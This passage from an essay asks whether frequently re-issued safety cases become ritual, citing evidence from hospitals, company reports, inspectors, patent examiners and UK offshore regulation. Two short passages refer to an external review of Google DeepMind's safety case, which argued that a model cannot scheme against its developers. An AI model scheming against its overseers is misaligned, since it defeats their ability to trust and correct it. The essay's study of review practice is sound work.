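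QNX's experience is the closest thing to direct evidence on repeated safety cases. The company prepared one for its operating system in 2010 and 2012 and then every year until 2016. Each time it made the argument twice, once in the usual notation for the auditors and once as a network of probabilities to convince its own engineers. All six safety cases satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the team asked engineers how each claim could be wrong instead of whether it was right, and according to Hobbs they found more than twenty problems that had previously been missed. Some would take time to fix, so QNX had to ask the certification body for thirteen temporary concessions.

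One of the missed problems was a mundane one involving an automated check, whose results programmers had to publish whenever they put a code change out for review. In each of the earlier cases, somebody asked the programmers whether they did this, they said yes, and a sample of the records supported their answer. In 2018 somebody asked whether they could think of a time when they had not done it, and some could. When a reviewer sent code back for changes, the programmers did not always publish new results with the revised code. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

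QNX also tests its software by deliberately introducing faults, but the engineers found they could not show that these faults resembled the random errors that happen in real use. Hobbs thought ordinary audits could have found all the examples in the paper, but wrote that they had not.

This is a company's account of its own product, with no comparison group. Hobbs doesn't report how much text QNX carried forward or how old each problem was, and a first case built on the usual question might have missed just as much. Still, QNX asked the same question six times and got the same reassuring answer, which counts against the hope that repetition alone will reveal problems.

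Whether speed makes this worse is less obvious than it looks. Take some invented numbers. The pump's safety case contains 200 claims, and over a year changes to the pump make 24 of them false. If the writers notice and correct three quarters of those, six false claims are left at the end of the year. It makes no difference whether they re-issued the case once, with 24 false claims to find, or every month, with two new ones each time. In general, if *c* claims become false in a year and writers notice a share *e* of them, then

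false claims added per year = *c*(1 − *e*)

and the number of re-issues does not appear. A short release interval does harm here only if it lowers *e*. It may well do so, because a writer with two days to finish will check less than one with two months. But it could also raise *e*, since the effects of last week's change are easier to trace than those of a change made last spring. And each new version is another chance to catch an old error, provided that somebody rereads the parts that have not changed.

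### What happens to notes that hospital staff rewrite every day

American hospitals offer the largest body of data on documents that people have to write repeatedly. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed all 104 million notes, containing 33 billion words, about adult patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system from 2015 to 2020. They counted text as duplicated if a run of ten words had already appeared in a note about the same patient. By this measure, 50.1% of the words were duplicated. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes, and the rest came from colleagues' notes.

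The differences between types of note matter most for safety cases. Doctors' progress notes and nurses' care plans, which must be comprehensive and updated at least daily, consisted mostly of duplicated text. Notes on a single event, such as a phone call, had much less. Surgeons' notes on operations also had little duplication, even though they are long, and a surgeon writes each one only once. The copying therefore seems to result from requiring a complete document at short intervals, since length alone does not explain it. However, Steinkamp and colleagues compared different kinds of note and did not observe what happens when a hospital changes the schedule for one kind.

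For the common types of note that they followed over time, the duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise is probably an artefact, because their collection began in January 2015 and a note from that spring had few earlier notes to match. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports a slower increase at an academic medical centre, where median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In 2018 staff there typed 29.4% of the average note and copied 14.7%, and the remaining 55.9% came from templates. Anyone looking for carried-forward text in safety cases should probably check for template text at least as carefully as for copied text.

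Steinkamp and colleagues don't blame the staff for copying, because many facts about a patient stay true for years and copying them into the latest note is the main way to keep them where a busy doctor will see them. Banning copying would scatter the information across hundreds of notes. They also warn that a copied mistake can spread through a record until nobody can correct every instance. Their figures can't show how often that happens, because they counted words rather than mistakes.

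Like a safety case, a patient note has to be complete and up to date under time pressure. But nobody is trying to prove that the patient is well, and no board has to approve the note. The comparison is more telling in one respect, because the copying happened even though there was no favoured conclusion to protect.

### Company reports that stay the same until something goes wrong

Managers who write annual reports have a motive closer to that of safety case writers, since they are describing their own company and want to reassure the reader. The annual report that publicly traded American companies file, called a 10-K, includes a section on the risks they face. Cohen and colleagues observe that companies by default repeat what they said in their last report.

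In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) compared the text of annual and quarterly reports with earlier ones for the whole American stock market from 1995 to 2014. An investor who bought shares in companies whose reports had changed little, and bet against those whose reports had changed a lot, would have earned up to 7% a year more than the usual risk factors would predict, and over 22% more using only changes in the section on risks. Companies that rewrote their reports went on to have worse earnings and more bankruptcies, but share prices did not react on the day of filing because investors missed the news in the reports.

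Their main example involves infusion pumps. In February 2010, Baxter International filed a report that mentioned its Colleague pump far more often than the previous year's report. The earlier report had warned of possible "additional charges" related to the pump, and the new one changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not move. About ten weeks later, the press reported that federal regulators had imposed a large recall, and the shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around the news.

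This evidence is partly reassuring about writers. Companies that left their text unchanged had, on average, nothing bad to report, so most of the copying was justified. When something went wrong, the writers changed the old text. Cohen and colleagues found that 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and they suggest this is partly because shareholders sue companies that leave out bad news. An engineer who leaves a doubt out of a safety case seldom faces such an immediate consequence. The readers' failure is more worrying, because even an honest correction did little good when it was surrounded by pages of familiar text.

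Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that 10-K reports grew longer, more repetitive and harder to read between 1996 and 2013. They contained more boilerplate and more text that stayed the same from year to year, but less specific information. By 2013, the median report contained about 3,300 words repeated verbatim from its other sections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*.

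Companies filed these reports once a year throughout, so a shorter interval can't explain why they grew longer. Dyer and colleagues attribute most of the extra length to new requirements from regulators and accounting standard-setters, and three of 150 topics account for virtually all of it. Boilerplate can evidently accumulate even in yearly reports when the list of things to cover keeps growing. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, counted over twelve times as many changes per report at the end of their period as at the start, in documents about six times as long. Both results can be true if writers make many small edits and leave most of the text unchanged.

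### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

Copied safety paperwork came to light after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. That June, a committee of the US Congress compared the spill response plans of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said the plans were about 90% identical. Four of the five discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. BP's plan and two others listed the same wildlife expert, who had died years earlier.

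These plans were closer to safety cases than patient notes or annual reports are. The law required them, a federal regulator approved them, and they were supposed to show that a company could cope with a disaster. But the companies seem to have copied from one another, and the references to walruses suggest that some of the text was first written for Arctic waters. Rapid re-issue had little to do with it. The walruses were a harmless error, but the plans also shared confident claims about the companies' ability to deal with a large spill, which turned out to be badly wrong. Inflated recovery figures are also harder for a reader to notice than a misplaced walrus.

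### When a new version costs almost nothing

A language model can turn last month's safety case and a list of changes into a fluent new document in minutes. It would probably remove obvious errors like the walruses, but it might well leave the inflated claims, since nothing in their wording shows that they are inflated. A reviewer would then lose the clue that nobody had checked the page.

Machine drafting would also hide carried-forward text. Steinkamp and colleagues' method catches only exact copies, so a reworded paragraph counts as new even if nobody has looked at the facts behind it. The pattern in company reports depends on people changing text only when they have a reason to. If software rewords every sentence in every version, a changed sentence no longer suggests that anybody had something to report. These are predictions from how the measurements work. A company could avoid the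 problem by telling the model to keep unchanged passages word for word.

Research on machine-written safety cases is at an early stage, and some of it concerns old models. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites earlier work that used GPT-4, released in 2023, to help generate safety cases, and a later version of the same model to generate defeaters. Current models are far more capable and would presumably do better. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) adds that researchers have paid limited attention to detecting bias when software evaluates assurance cases. To judge machine drafting properly, one would want to compare how many false or unsupported claims a current model and a competent engineer each put into the same case.

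*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind case meant to show that a model cannot scheme against its developers. The outside reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, unresolved defeaters and missing explanations of why the evidence supported the claims. To check the logic, two reviewers each worked through every element of one branch, then criticised each other's findings. A model can write another draft long before two people can finish such a check. Models can also help with the checking, but in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) they sometimes invented faults or wrote reviews too generic to help the case's developers much.

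Habli and colleagues think that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, and that this might not happen if software wrote the safety case. An engineer who has to explain why new pump software cannot overdose a patient may discover while writing that it can. If a model has already written a plausible explanation, the engineer only has to agree with it and could miss the problem.

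## Do reviewers find less when reviews are frequent?

The third step of the argument about rapid re-issue is that when safety cases arrive often, reviewers get worse at catching the copied claims and outdated tests that hurried writers leave in them. People usually call this reviewer fatigue, but that name covers at least four effects. A reviewer may be tired from other reviews that day, have fewer hours for each case, face a deadline, or see serious faults so seldom that they stop expecting any. A company can have one of these problems without the others. If it hired twelve times as many reviewers when it moved from yearly to monthly cases, each case would get as many hours as before, but reviewers would still rarely see a serious fault.

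There is almost no direct evidence on whether people who review safety cases find less when reviews are frequent. Interviews with practitioners are a poor way to study this, because a reviewer who has stopped noticing faults doesn't know it. The closest example is QNX, whose auditors passed six flawed safety cases in a row, but nobody knows whether the auditors got worse over the six or missed the same things from the start. The useful measurements are of people who check other things for a living.

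### Several inspections in one day

Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 food-safety inspections of restaurants and similar places by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in New Jersey and Illinois. Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so a lenient inspector or a clean kitchen can't explain the drop. Scheduling can't explain it either, because places with worse records were, if anything, inspected very slightly later in the day.

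The effect is real but small. Ibanez and Toffel report in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* that the average visit lasted 63 minutes and found about 2.4 violations, so a drop of 3.15% is roughly one fewer violation for every 13 visits. On the fourth visit of the day, an inspector would record about 9% fewer violations than on the first. Fewer than one in ten inspections were the inspector's fourth or later that day.

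The same study also found that the result of one inspection affects the next, which may matter more for safety cases. For each violation inspectors recorded at one establishment, they recorded 1.51% more at the next, which was a different business. They also recorded more after visiting a place that had clearly got worse since its last inspection, but they were not noticeably more lenient after visiting one that had improved. So a bad result seems to make inspectors look harder for a while. A reviewer who approves one sound release after another has no bad results to prompt a closer look. According to the published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, inspectors would find 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the effects of the previous result doubled.

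A better-known study found that judges refused parole more often the longer they went without a break. The finding is disputed because the cases did not come up in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to be heard last before a break.

### Half the hours for each case

Examiners at the US Patent Office do a job much closer to reviewing a safety case. They read a technical document by someone who wants approval, search for earlier inventions the applicant may not have mentioned, and explain any refusal in writing. On average they spend 19 hours on an application. One examiner told consultants hired by the office that there was "not enough time to do a proper job".

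The patent office expects senior examiners to work faster, and each promotion cuts the time allotted per application by roughly 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these promotions to measure how having less time affects a reviewer. They followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.2 million applications and compared each examiner with their own earlier record. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners were not simply getting easier ones.

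The table shows the hours for one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest, and the change in the share of applications that examiners granted. The grades are steps on the US federal pay scale.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
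| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications, so even the smaller figure of 10.3 points is a large change. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as the most junior grade in the table, the office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

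To check whether the higher grant rate meant weaker patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. For 44% of these inventions, both foreign offices had granted a patent. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents from GS-14 examiners than for patents from GS-7 examiners. This suggests that the extra approvals went to weaker applications, which makes an approval less reliable evidence of quality.

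Examiners mainly cut back on the work that takes the most time. The most time-consuming ground for refusing a patent is that the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person. To argue this, an examiner has to find several earlier documents, each covering part of the invention, and explain why someone would have combined them. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of their refusals that rested on obviousness fell by 5 percentage points. A smaller share of the earlier work listed in each patent also came from their own searches. Their use of the quicker grounds for refusal fell much less.

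A reviewer of safety cases who did the same would still check that every claim had some evidence, but would have less time to consider whether two parts of the system were dangerous together, as the fuel valve and hot-air duct on the Nimrod were.

Less supervision is the main rival explanation, because the last two promotions let examiners sign off more decisions alone. However, grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such authority, and tended to fall again as an examiner spent years in the same grade. By examiners' ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate was over 5 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. If less supervision had simply let them do lazier work, we would expect the rate to have stayed high.

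The patent result depends on a legal rule that an examiner must grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it, so running out of time leads to approval. A safety case is supposed to be refused unless the company shows that its system is safe, so a strict reviewer who ran out of time would send the case back, which would delay the company without reducing safety.

In practice, many reviewers are probably closer to the patent examiner's position, as the Nimrod reviewers were. If a company has announced a release date and its reviewers need a definite objection to stop the release, they are working under the patent rule, even if the official procedure is different.

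Frequent safety cases also have an advantage here, because a monthly safety case should contain fewer changes than a yearly one, whereas the Patent Office cut examiners' hours without making the applications any simpler. The patent evidence is therefore a warning about too few hours for the amount of new material, not about too many documents.

### Decisions just before a deadline

A reviewer can have enough hours in total and still make a rushed decision at the end. The best-known evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has target dates for reviewing new drugs. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that approvals bunched up shortly before these dates. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a target date were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal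 from the market, than drugs it approved at other times.

FDA staff disputed the data and said the pattern did not hold up in their own analysis, but Carpenter and colleagues stood by their main result. Serious safety problems such as withdrawals are rare, so how a few drugs are classified can make a large difference. The drugs still under review in the final weeks may also have been the ones that raised the most doubts to begin with. The finding is plausible but too uncertain to be used to estimate how much harm a deadline causes.

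Food inspectors face a smaller deadline every day, when their shift ends. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors recorded 5.07% fewer violations when an inspection looked likely to run past their usual finishing time. The establishments in these inspections had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the others, so one would have expected the inspectors to find more. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for the exact hour of the day, which is not very surprising because the end of a shift and the hour of the day largely go together.

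How much reviewers find in a safety case depends a lot on when they receive it. A team that is scheduled to have a month but gets the case two days before launch has too little time, and releasing less often wouldn't fix that. Monthly releases create twelve such deadlines a year instead of one. But a company that misses a monthly release can try again in a few weeks, while one that misses a yearly release may have to wait much longer, so each monthly deadline could put less pressure on the reviewer.

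### Faults that seldom appear

Airport screeners look for weapons in bags that almost never contain them. Radiologists who check mammograms are also looking for something rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first to test in the laboratory how rarity affects this kind of search. People looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later work that found the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and describes the effect as stubborn.

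When safety cases are issued more often, a smaller share of them contain a new serious flaw, even if the system is no safer. Suppose changes to the insulin pump introduce one serious flaw every two years. If the company issues a new case every year, half of the cases will contain a new flaw. If it issues one every month, only one in 24 will, and reviewers would be right to approve almost every case. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't change the proportion of cases with a new flaw.

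But reviewers of safety cases have an advantage over airport screeners, because a flaw they miss usually turns up again in the next version, while a missed knife goes onto the plane. If reviewers missed 30% of flaws in each monthly review, and looked at everything afresh each time, they would miss fewer than 3% of flaws three months running. That is better than the 7% they might miss in a single yearly review, although patients would be using the faulty pump in the meantime. The advantage disappears if reviewers skip a passage because they approved it last month.

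More time may not fix this problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering, which would explain why slowing people down did so little.

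It's hard to know how much of this applies to a written argument. Someone looking at an X-ray image searches for a familiar kind of object and quickly decides whether it is there. A reviewer of a safety case has to follow the reasoning, work out what might be missing and write comments. Small faults are also common in safety cases, even if serious ones are rare. For example, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case found poorly defined terms and unexplained steps. Finding such faults every month might keep a reviewer alert, or it might convince them that they are being thorough while they miss a serious flaw. Either way, the laboratory miss rates shouldn't be applied to safety case reviews.

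### The same reviewers at the same place

Reviewers who see a new version of the same safety case every few weeks will get to know the system and the people who wrote the case. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined how such familiarity affects people who inspect factories for global brands. The data covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. The auditors checked for child labour, forced labour, unsafe workplaces, illegal pay and similar violations.

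Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when at least one auditor had been to the factory before. Part of any such drop could come from real improvement, since factories fix problems between visits, and a second audit typically found nearly one violation fewer than the first. Short and colleagues adjusted for how many times the company had already audited the factory, and the 4% is the difference after that adjustment.

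The data can't show why it happens. Returning auditors may look again where they found problems last time and overlook the rest, or they may have become friendly with the managers. More innocently, they may have learned which odd-looking practices are fine. Several managers at auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same person back could make an audit quicker and so cheaper, which suggests that returning auditors skip some work.

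Audits found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for them than when the buyer did, which is about twice the effect of familiarity.

Teams with longer-serving auditors, by contrast, reported more violations, though each extra year of service added less. Teams also reported about one more violation for every seven extra courses that their most highly trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. The food inspectors also recorded slightly more violations as they gained experience.

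The patent examiners' record is more mixed. Allowing for promotions, their grant rate rose by more than 7 percentage points after the first two years, stayed there for a while, and then fell back to its starting level by the time they had 14 years' experience. Frakes and Wasserman think the decline may reflect examiners learning to put together better grounds for refusal, until the next promotion cuts the time they have to do it.

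More experienced reviewers tend to find more, but reviewers who have already been to a particular site tend to find slightly less there. Frequent re-issue gives a small team more of both kinds of experience. The team would review twelve cases in a year instead of one, and should get better at reviewing much sooner, but all twelve would be about the same system.

### What carries over to a small expert team

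Four specialists who receive a long safety case every few weeks and have several days to read it would have little reason to worry about fatigue from successive reviews within a day. The food inspectors repeated a standard visit of about an hour several times a day, on many days, and even then the loss was small. The specialists may well tire towards the end of a long document, but this would also happen if they received it once a year.

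The loss of hours is the effect most likely to carry over to safety reviews, because patent examiners are also technical specialists who read long documents, and the study followed the same people as their time shrank. If the four specialists must cover more new material in the same working week, they will probably keep up the routine checks and cut back on the difficult ones. The size of the effect could be quite different, because a safety team isn't bound by the patent rule and can ask for more time, though the company may refuse.

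The effect of deadline pressure should carry over to safety cases too, since drug reviewers also work in expert teams on long applications, but the dispute over the FDA's data leaves the size of the effect unknown. The effect of rarity is harder to judge. Serious flaws will certainly be rarer in each case under a faster schedule, and a team that has approved 23 sound versions will find it hard to read the next one as if it might be dangerous. But nobody has run Wolfe's experiment with technical arguments, so we don't know whether the team would miss 1% of the flaws or 20% as a result.

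Familiarity could even be an advantage for this team. A factory auditor works largely from a fixed list of possible violations, so a newcomer can do most of the job on the first day. But a reviewer has to know how a pump works to see that new dosing software might drain its battery. Someone new to the pump might spend most of the available time learning that and never reach the flaw. I still expect some of the factory result to apply to passages that haven't changed, which a returning reviewer has good reason to skip.

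None of these studies varied how often the same thing came back for approval, which is the central issue in the argument about rapid re-issue. The evidence that frequent reviews find less is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns the effect of hours per case. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case, with the same hidden flaw and the same number of hours. One group would be new to the case, and the other would already have approved several earlier versions.

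## What happened when a regulator stopped asking for a new safety case every three years?

The closest thing to a real test of less frequent re-issue comes from British offshore oil and gas. Companies had to submit a new safety case for each installation (a production platform or a drilling rig) every three years until the government dropped that requirement in 2006. If frequent re-issue turns safety cases into ritual, the cases should have become more useful afterwards.

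### The rules that followed Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that the operator of every installation should have to submit a safety case to the regulator.

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put this into law. Companies sent their cases to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and after 30 November 1995 they could not legally run an installation without an accepted one. The rules required seven types of case, including separate ones for design, operation and dismantling. A material change needed its own case, and so did a combined operation, in which two installations work together. Companies also had to update their cases every three years.

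### What the first cases achieved

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined the effects of the rules before any three-yearly updates were due. It drew on two studies by HSE staff and three by Aberdeen University. The university estimated that the rules would cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast.

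Nineteen companies reported spending £971 million on the rules and Cullen's other recommendations from 1992 to 1995. About 80% went on physical changes to installations, including £202 million for refuges where crews could shelter in an emergency. Writing safety cases cost £134.5 million, about 14% of the total. The companies could quantify less than £20 million in financial benefits so far, though all of them said there were considerable benefits that they couldn't measure.

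To estimate the effect on risk, HSE staff used 13 safety cases that gave enough figures to compare each installation before and after its planned improvements. Across the 13, expected deaths fell by roughly 70%, from 4 a year to about 1.2.

These were predictions calculated by the operators and their contractors, and an operator that needed HSE's acceptance had an interest in showing that its remaining risk would be low. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and HSE warned that some of the reduction probably came from commercial plans and other work after Piper Alpha. The figure shows that companies writing their first safety cases reported finding a good deal to improve, but we can't tell from it how many lives the rules saved.

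When HSE's assessors had a concern about a safety case, they sent the company a written "Issue Note". In a limited sample, about 10% of these notes led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to how the company managed safety. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% led it only to send more information.

Some of the changes behind the ten per cent figure were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after HSE warned of the risk that its moorings would fail catastrophically. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE also thought that companies had fixed other problems in advance because they knew somebody would check.

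However, this result came from a first look. The same percentage for the second and third rounds would be the most useful number for the argument about re-issue. If it had dropped from 10% to 1%, most of the later submissions would have been close to ritual.

Managers were already complaining about paperwork in early 1995, so three-yearly re-issue can't have caused those complaints. One resented having to write separate cases for installations of identical design, a requirement that encourages copying even if no case is ever re-issued. The Aberdeen researchers expected repetition to help in one respect. Most companies had hired contractors to calculate the risks for the first round, and the researchers thought companies would probably do more of this work themselves in the next.

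### One case for the life of the installation

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, which took effect on 6 April 2006, ended the requirement for a new safety case every three years. Each installation now had one safety case, from the start of operations to dismantling, and the operator had to keep it up to date. Before making a material change to the installation, the operator had to revise the case and get HSE's acceptance.

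The company also had to carry out a "thorough review" of the case at least every five years. HSE's current guidance, *Thorough Reviews*, describes the purpose as checking that the whole case is still fundamentally sound. It suggests that the review team include staff who neither run the installation nor maintain the case. The company must consult the workers' safety representatives and send HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing. HSE can also order a review, and is most likely to do so if it suspects that the case doesn't match the installation, just as the Nimrod's safety case didn't match the aircraft.

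When HSE accepts a material change, the five-year deadline for a full review doesn't restart, because HSE assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change. If the deadline did restart, a company could put off the full review forever by making a small change every few years.

Companies still had to re-examine their cases on a fixed schedule, but they no longer had to send HSE a complete new version to assess, which HSE hoped would save time. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) quotes the original aims, which included relieving unnecessary burdens, making the case more valuable to the company and encouraging continuous improvement. As a minimum, HSE wanted to move a significant proportion of the resources it spent on assessing documents to inspection and verification, which it expected to do more for safety.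 Inspectors who go offshore can find physical problems, such as corroded pipes, that they can't find by reading a safety case.

The 2020 review includes a worked example of the difference over the 25-year life of a typical production installation:

| Reason for submitting a case | 1992 rules | 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 |
| Start of operation | 1 | 1 |
| Three-yearly update | 6 | 0 |
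| Material change | 4 | 4 |
| Combined operations | 3 | 0 |
| Dismantling | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **6** |

On average, that is one submission every 19 months under the old rules and one every four years under the new ones. But HSE calculated these numbers from assumptions about a typical platform, not from a count of real submissions. It also assumed that two of the material-change cases would each be submitted with a three-yearly update, but seems to have counted each pair as two submissions. Counting each pair once would reduce the old total to 14.

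Only six of the ten submissions saved come from ending the three-yearly updates. The other four come from replacing the design case with an earlier, simpler notification and from no longer requiring a safety case for combined operations. The total for the new rules also leaves out the thorough reviews, of which there would be about four in 25 years, so the companies' own periodic work fell much less than the amount HSE had to read.

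The saving also depends on how often a platform changes. With ten material changes instead of four, its operator would still submit 12 cases under the new rules. The same would be true of the similar trigger that Buhl and colleagues sketched for AI models.

### HSE's verdict on its own reform

HSE concluded in 2020 that the reform had met all its original aims. It said that turning the safety case into a "living document" had made the process more meaningful than an "academic exercise" to satisfy the regulator. We would expect this if rapid re-issue turns safety cases into ritual, but there is little evidence for HSE's conclusion.

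HSE was judging its own reform and had little reason to examine it closely. By 2020 the 2005 rules applied only to inland waters such as estuaries, where nobody was producing oil or gas, so HSE agreed on a "light touch" review. It commissioned an expert to do a desk study of whether the reform had met its original aims.

HSE also surveyed companies, safety representatives and its own inspectors, and their answers were very favourable. Of the 21 people who answered for companies, 20 agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. The one who disagreed credited the company's whole safety management system rather than "one safety case that few people read". However, HSE did not ask any of these groups whether ending the three-yearly updates had made a difference. People can think highly of safety cases without having a view on how often a company should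 submit one.

Several of the improvements that HSE credits to the reform are unrelated to how often safety cases were re-issued. Under the new rules, companies told HSE about a design earlier, when it was still easy to change. They also had to summarise in the safety case how they had consulted safety representatives. Either change could have made safety cases more useful even if the three-yearly updates had continued.

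The review says that HSE was able to move a significant amount of resources to inspection, but not how many inspectors moved or how many more visits they made. It says "it could thus be argued" that more inspection helps safety, and adds that a culture of "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's phrase, doesn't develop when inspectors spend more time on site. That is a reasonable hope, but the review offers no measurements to support it.

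No comparison of accidents isolates the effect of the reform. Disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare to compare their numbers before and after 2006. Oil and gas leaks are more common, but they also depend on the age of the platforms, how much companies spend on maintenance and what other rules are in force. Wilson (2025), in the minutes of an advisory committee on major offshore accidents, records that HSE attributed about 60–65% of reportable leaks that year to the condition of equipment. This fits HSE's argument for putting inspectors on platforms, but it doesn't show that the reform put more inspectors there or that they prevented any leaks.

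### The cases kept growing

Twelve years after the three-yearly updates ended, two consultants in Aberdeen, Thompson and Taylor (2018), described a system that sounds much like a ritual. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* reports that safety cases ran to 800 pages or more and that most of the workforce never read them. Thompson and Taylor saw a growing perception that safety cases had once challenged how companies designed and ran their installations, but now served to comply with the regulator's demands in a "tick box" fashion. They called this "at best ill-advised and at worst dangerous".

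Thompson and Taylor attribute this mainly to what a safety case had to contain, rather than how often it was re-issued. The safety case rules had grown from 17 regulations in 1992 to 41 in 2015. A case also had to be self-contained, so companies copied in material that already existed in searchable databases. HSE's specialists each assessed the case from their own point of view, with separate templates for subjects such as diving, corrosion and occupational health. One might want the size of the opening in a relief valve, and another the details of the electrical protection. The case even had to cover room temperatures and washbasins, because another set of offshore regulations dealt with them. Thompson and Taylor think this information matters but doubt that it belongs in a document about major accidents.

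They also point out that HSE accepts a case for the life of the installation and can afterwards comment only on material changes or on a company's failure to follow its own case. This may make cases longer, because a specialist who expects to read the whole document only once has good reason to ask for everything then. The 2005 reform could therefore have led to fewer but longer submissions. This is a guess, and HSE still has some chance to return to a case because it can order a thorough review.

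Thompson and Taylor offer an opinion, without data on how long safety cases used to be or how many had reached 800 pages. The opinion is well informed, since they are consultants and consultants write many of these documents. They even ask whether the system is "simply a tool for keeping consultants and others busy in well-paid jobs".

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the European Union introduced a directive on offshore safety modelled largely on the British system. Britain implemented it in 2015 through new regulations, which replaced the 2005 ones everywhere companies were working. A safety case still lasted for the life of an installation, but companies had to add material on environmental accidents and a corporate policy on preventing major accidents. By July 2018, all 320 installations had moved to the new rules with revised cases.

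*Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), HSE's evidence review of these rules, reports that safety cases were still getting longer and that some ran to over 1,000 pages. Companies said they had to include more detail and repeat themselves more often, and that the length put workers off reading the documents. A safety representative called the safety case "almost impenetrable". One company thought the extra work of producing and maintaining it took resources that could have gone into real safety improvements.

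Where a company had not marked its changes, inspectors had to read and assess the entire document. Some companies had rewritten the whole case, which then needed a complete new assessment. A clear list of changes would have saved the inspectors a lot of reading, even if companies had re-issued their cases just as often.

In the official review that followed, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), HSE linked the larger safety cases to the EU's more prescriptive requirements. It promised better guidance and said the next review should cover the problem again.

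Both accounts of very long safety cases come from during or just after the move to the 2015 rules, when every installation had to revise its case within three years. Cases may have grown mostly then, and nobody seems to have measured their length between 2006 and 2015, so it is hard to conclude that they grew even though companies re-issued them less often. HSE's favourable review of the 2005 reform used the same surveys and workshops from the summer of 2019 as the complaints about length, so those complaints are not a separate, later check on its findings.

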